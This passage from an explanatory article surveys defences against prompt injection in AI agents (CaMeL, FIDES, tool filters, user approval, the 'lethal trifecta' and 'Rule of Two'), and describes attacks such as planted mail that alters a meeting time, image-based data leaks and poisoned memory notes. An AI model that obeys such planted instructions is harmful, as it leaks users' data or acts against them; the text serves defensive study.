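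When CaMeL's model writes a program that won't run, the agent fails the task but leaks nothing. This happened in up to 68% of runs, depending on the model. A stronger planner should therefore complete more tasks, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) cites a completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo, more than double the figures in the table. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that their multi-agent version lost less usefulness with more capable models. The low scores are thus partly due to small models, but better planning can't help when a policy forbids the tool call.

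CapLite's design accounts for both its result, zero successful attacks out of 13,935, and its limits. It doesn't restrict times, the text of messages or the final answer, so the stranger's false time of 11:30 would still get through. Even a harmless run of the meeting example would probably stop for confirmation, since the request gives neither the calendar entry's identifier nor Ana's address. A plan without code also can't repeat an action for each item in a list the agent hasn't read yet.

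Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, so their figures don't belong in the same table. Averaged over the four kinds of work, an undefended agent completed 84.3% of tasks, compared with 41.9% for an agent with the policies alone and 50.0% for one with both FIDES and the policies. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, the advantage of FIDES over policies alone grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Many of the remaining failures were by design. In several banking tasks, the user wants the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but FIDES blocks the payment because the file is untrusted.

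Successful attacks fell from 152 to zero, but Costa and colleagues reached zero by excluding cases in which the policies permitted the action or the attack changed only some text. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against FIDES. So FIDES stopped every violation of its policies, but planted text could still have some effect.

FIDES can also be expensive. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied both systems to 17 tasks on a desktop computer. FIDES used 51.7 million input tokens and cost $76.07, while CaMeL used 2.95 million and cost $5.40, though Costa and colleagues hadn't optimised FIDES for efficiency. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that 33 needed extra computation and that most couldn't support tasks that depend on what the agent reads.

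For some operators, a filter may be a better choice than CaMeL, because users will be tempted to switch from an assistant that fails most of its tasks to one without protection. On newly generated test cases in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL let 2.5% of attacks succeed and kept 27.5% of the agent's usefulness. The filter PromptArmor let 7.5% succeed and kept 90%. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had only about 40 cases, and an attacker who adapts to the filter may do better.

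### Fewer permissions

Operators can get part of the benefit without rebuilding the agent if they apply least privilege, the old rule that a program should have only the access it needs for its job. An assistant that answers questions about the calendar needs permission to read it but not edit it, and one that drafts replies doesn't need permission to send them.

The software can also apply the rule separately to each task. With AgentDojo's tool filter, the model selects the tools it will need before it reads any outside data, and the software switches off the rest. In Wen and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini, the filter cut the attack success rate from 30.66% to 8.34%, while the task completion rate fell only from 63.54% to 61.53%. Costa and colleagues counted 20 successful attacks with the filter and 152 without it.

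The attacks that remain tend to use tools the task requires. The agent needs the mail tool to move Ana's meeting, and the stranger's attack uses the same tool. Letting the tool send mail only to the meeting's invitees would help here too.

### Asking the user

When software can't tell whether a call is legitimate, it can ask the person who made the request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that a sufficiently vigilant user of a mail assistant would catch many attacks by noticing a wrong recipient or altered text. Reviewing a message is fairly easy on a desktop screen but much harder through a voice assistant. Even a careful user can't catch some attacks, because they hide stolen data in characters that don't appear on the screen.

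The larger difficulty is keeping users vigilant. If one outgoing mail in 1,000 is malicious, a user who approves every mail unread makes the right choice 99.9% of the time, so users learn from experience that reading is a waste of effort. Costa and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue and warn that attackers can also manipulate the person who approves, but they don't measure either effect.

Asking the user less often should help. *Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes tiers of risk, with the strictest checks and multi-factor approval for actions that are irreversible or visible outside the organisation, such as bank transfers. Multi-factor approval confirms that the right person is answering, but it doesn't help that person check whether Ana's address is correct. CapLite's questions are more useful for this because each concerns a specific value that the user never supplied. The benchmark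 left these questions unanswered and counted the tasks as failures. They made up 8% to 12% of the failures in runs without an attack.

### Not combining three capabilities

In 2025 Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the user's private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack, even if the model obeys every instruction it reads.

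Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from later that year, extends the idea. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check should supervise the agent. For example, suppose an assistant reads strangers' mail and the user's calendar, and can delete calendar entries but not send anything. It avoids Willison's trifecta, which is about data theft, but breaks Meta's rule because a stranger's email could make it wipe the calendar.

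The meeting assistant has all three properties. The table shows what happens if its operator removes one.

| What the operator removes | What the assistant can still do | What a stranger's mail can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Answer mail about public events | Make it send unwanted messages from its account |
| Mail from strangers | Move meetings and notify people at the user's request | Nothing, because the assistant never reads it |
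| Sending and editing | Suggest a time and draft a message | Put a false time in the suggestion |

The rule is easy to break by accident. In EchoLeak, the images in Copilot's answers were enough to open a channel to the outside. Long-term memory can undo the separation between sessions if a note saved in a session that read strangers' mail is loaded into one that can send messages. Radware's attack on ChatGPT exploited a similar gap. An operator therefore has to treat saved notes as untrusted unless their source is known.

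### Official advice and what companies use

Official advice mostly concerns permissions and approval. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose lists of common security flaws many developers follow, ranks prompt injection as the top risk to applications built on language models. Its 2025 list also includes "excessive agency", which it divides into too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. OWASP recommends fewer and narrower tools, the minimum access that the user's task needs, human approval for high-impact actions, and authorisation checks in the systems that receive the tool calls rather than in the model.

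Public bodies take a similar view. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published advice by David C that a model reading a stranger's mail should have no more privileges than the stranger. This is stricter than ordinary least privilege, because the meeting assistant would lose its power to edit the calendar as soon as it opened the mail. The Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario also depends on an agent having too much authority.

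Companies have adopted parts of this approach. For example, Claude Desktop, Claude for Chrome and Agno have approval prompts, and smolagents has isolated code execution, but neither safeguard keeps untrusted text from influencing the plan.

The evidence that the stricter designs are in use is much weaker. Microsoft has published a tutorial for FIDES, and researchers spent much of 2026 extending CaMeL and testing it on new benchmarks. It is unclear how many companies run either system on real mailboxes. To do so, a company would have to label its data, write a policy for each tool and accept that the assistant will refuse some legitimate requests.
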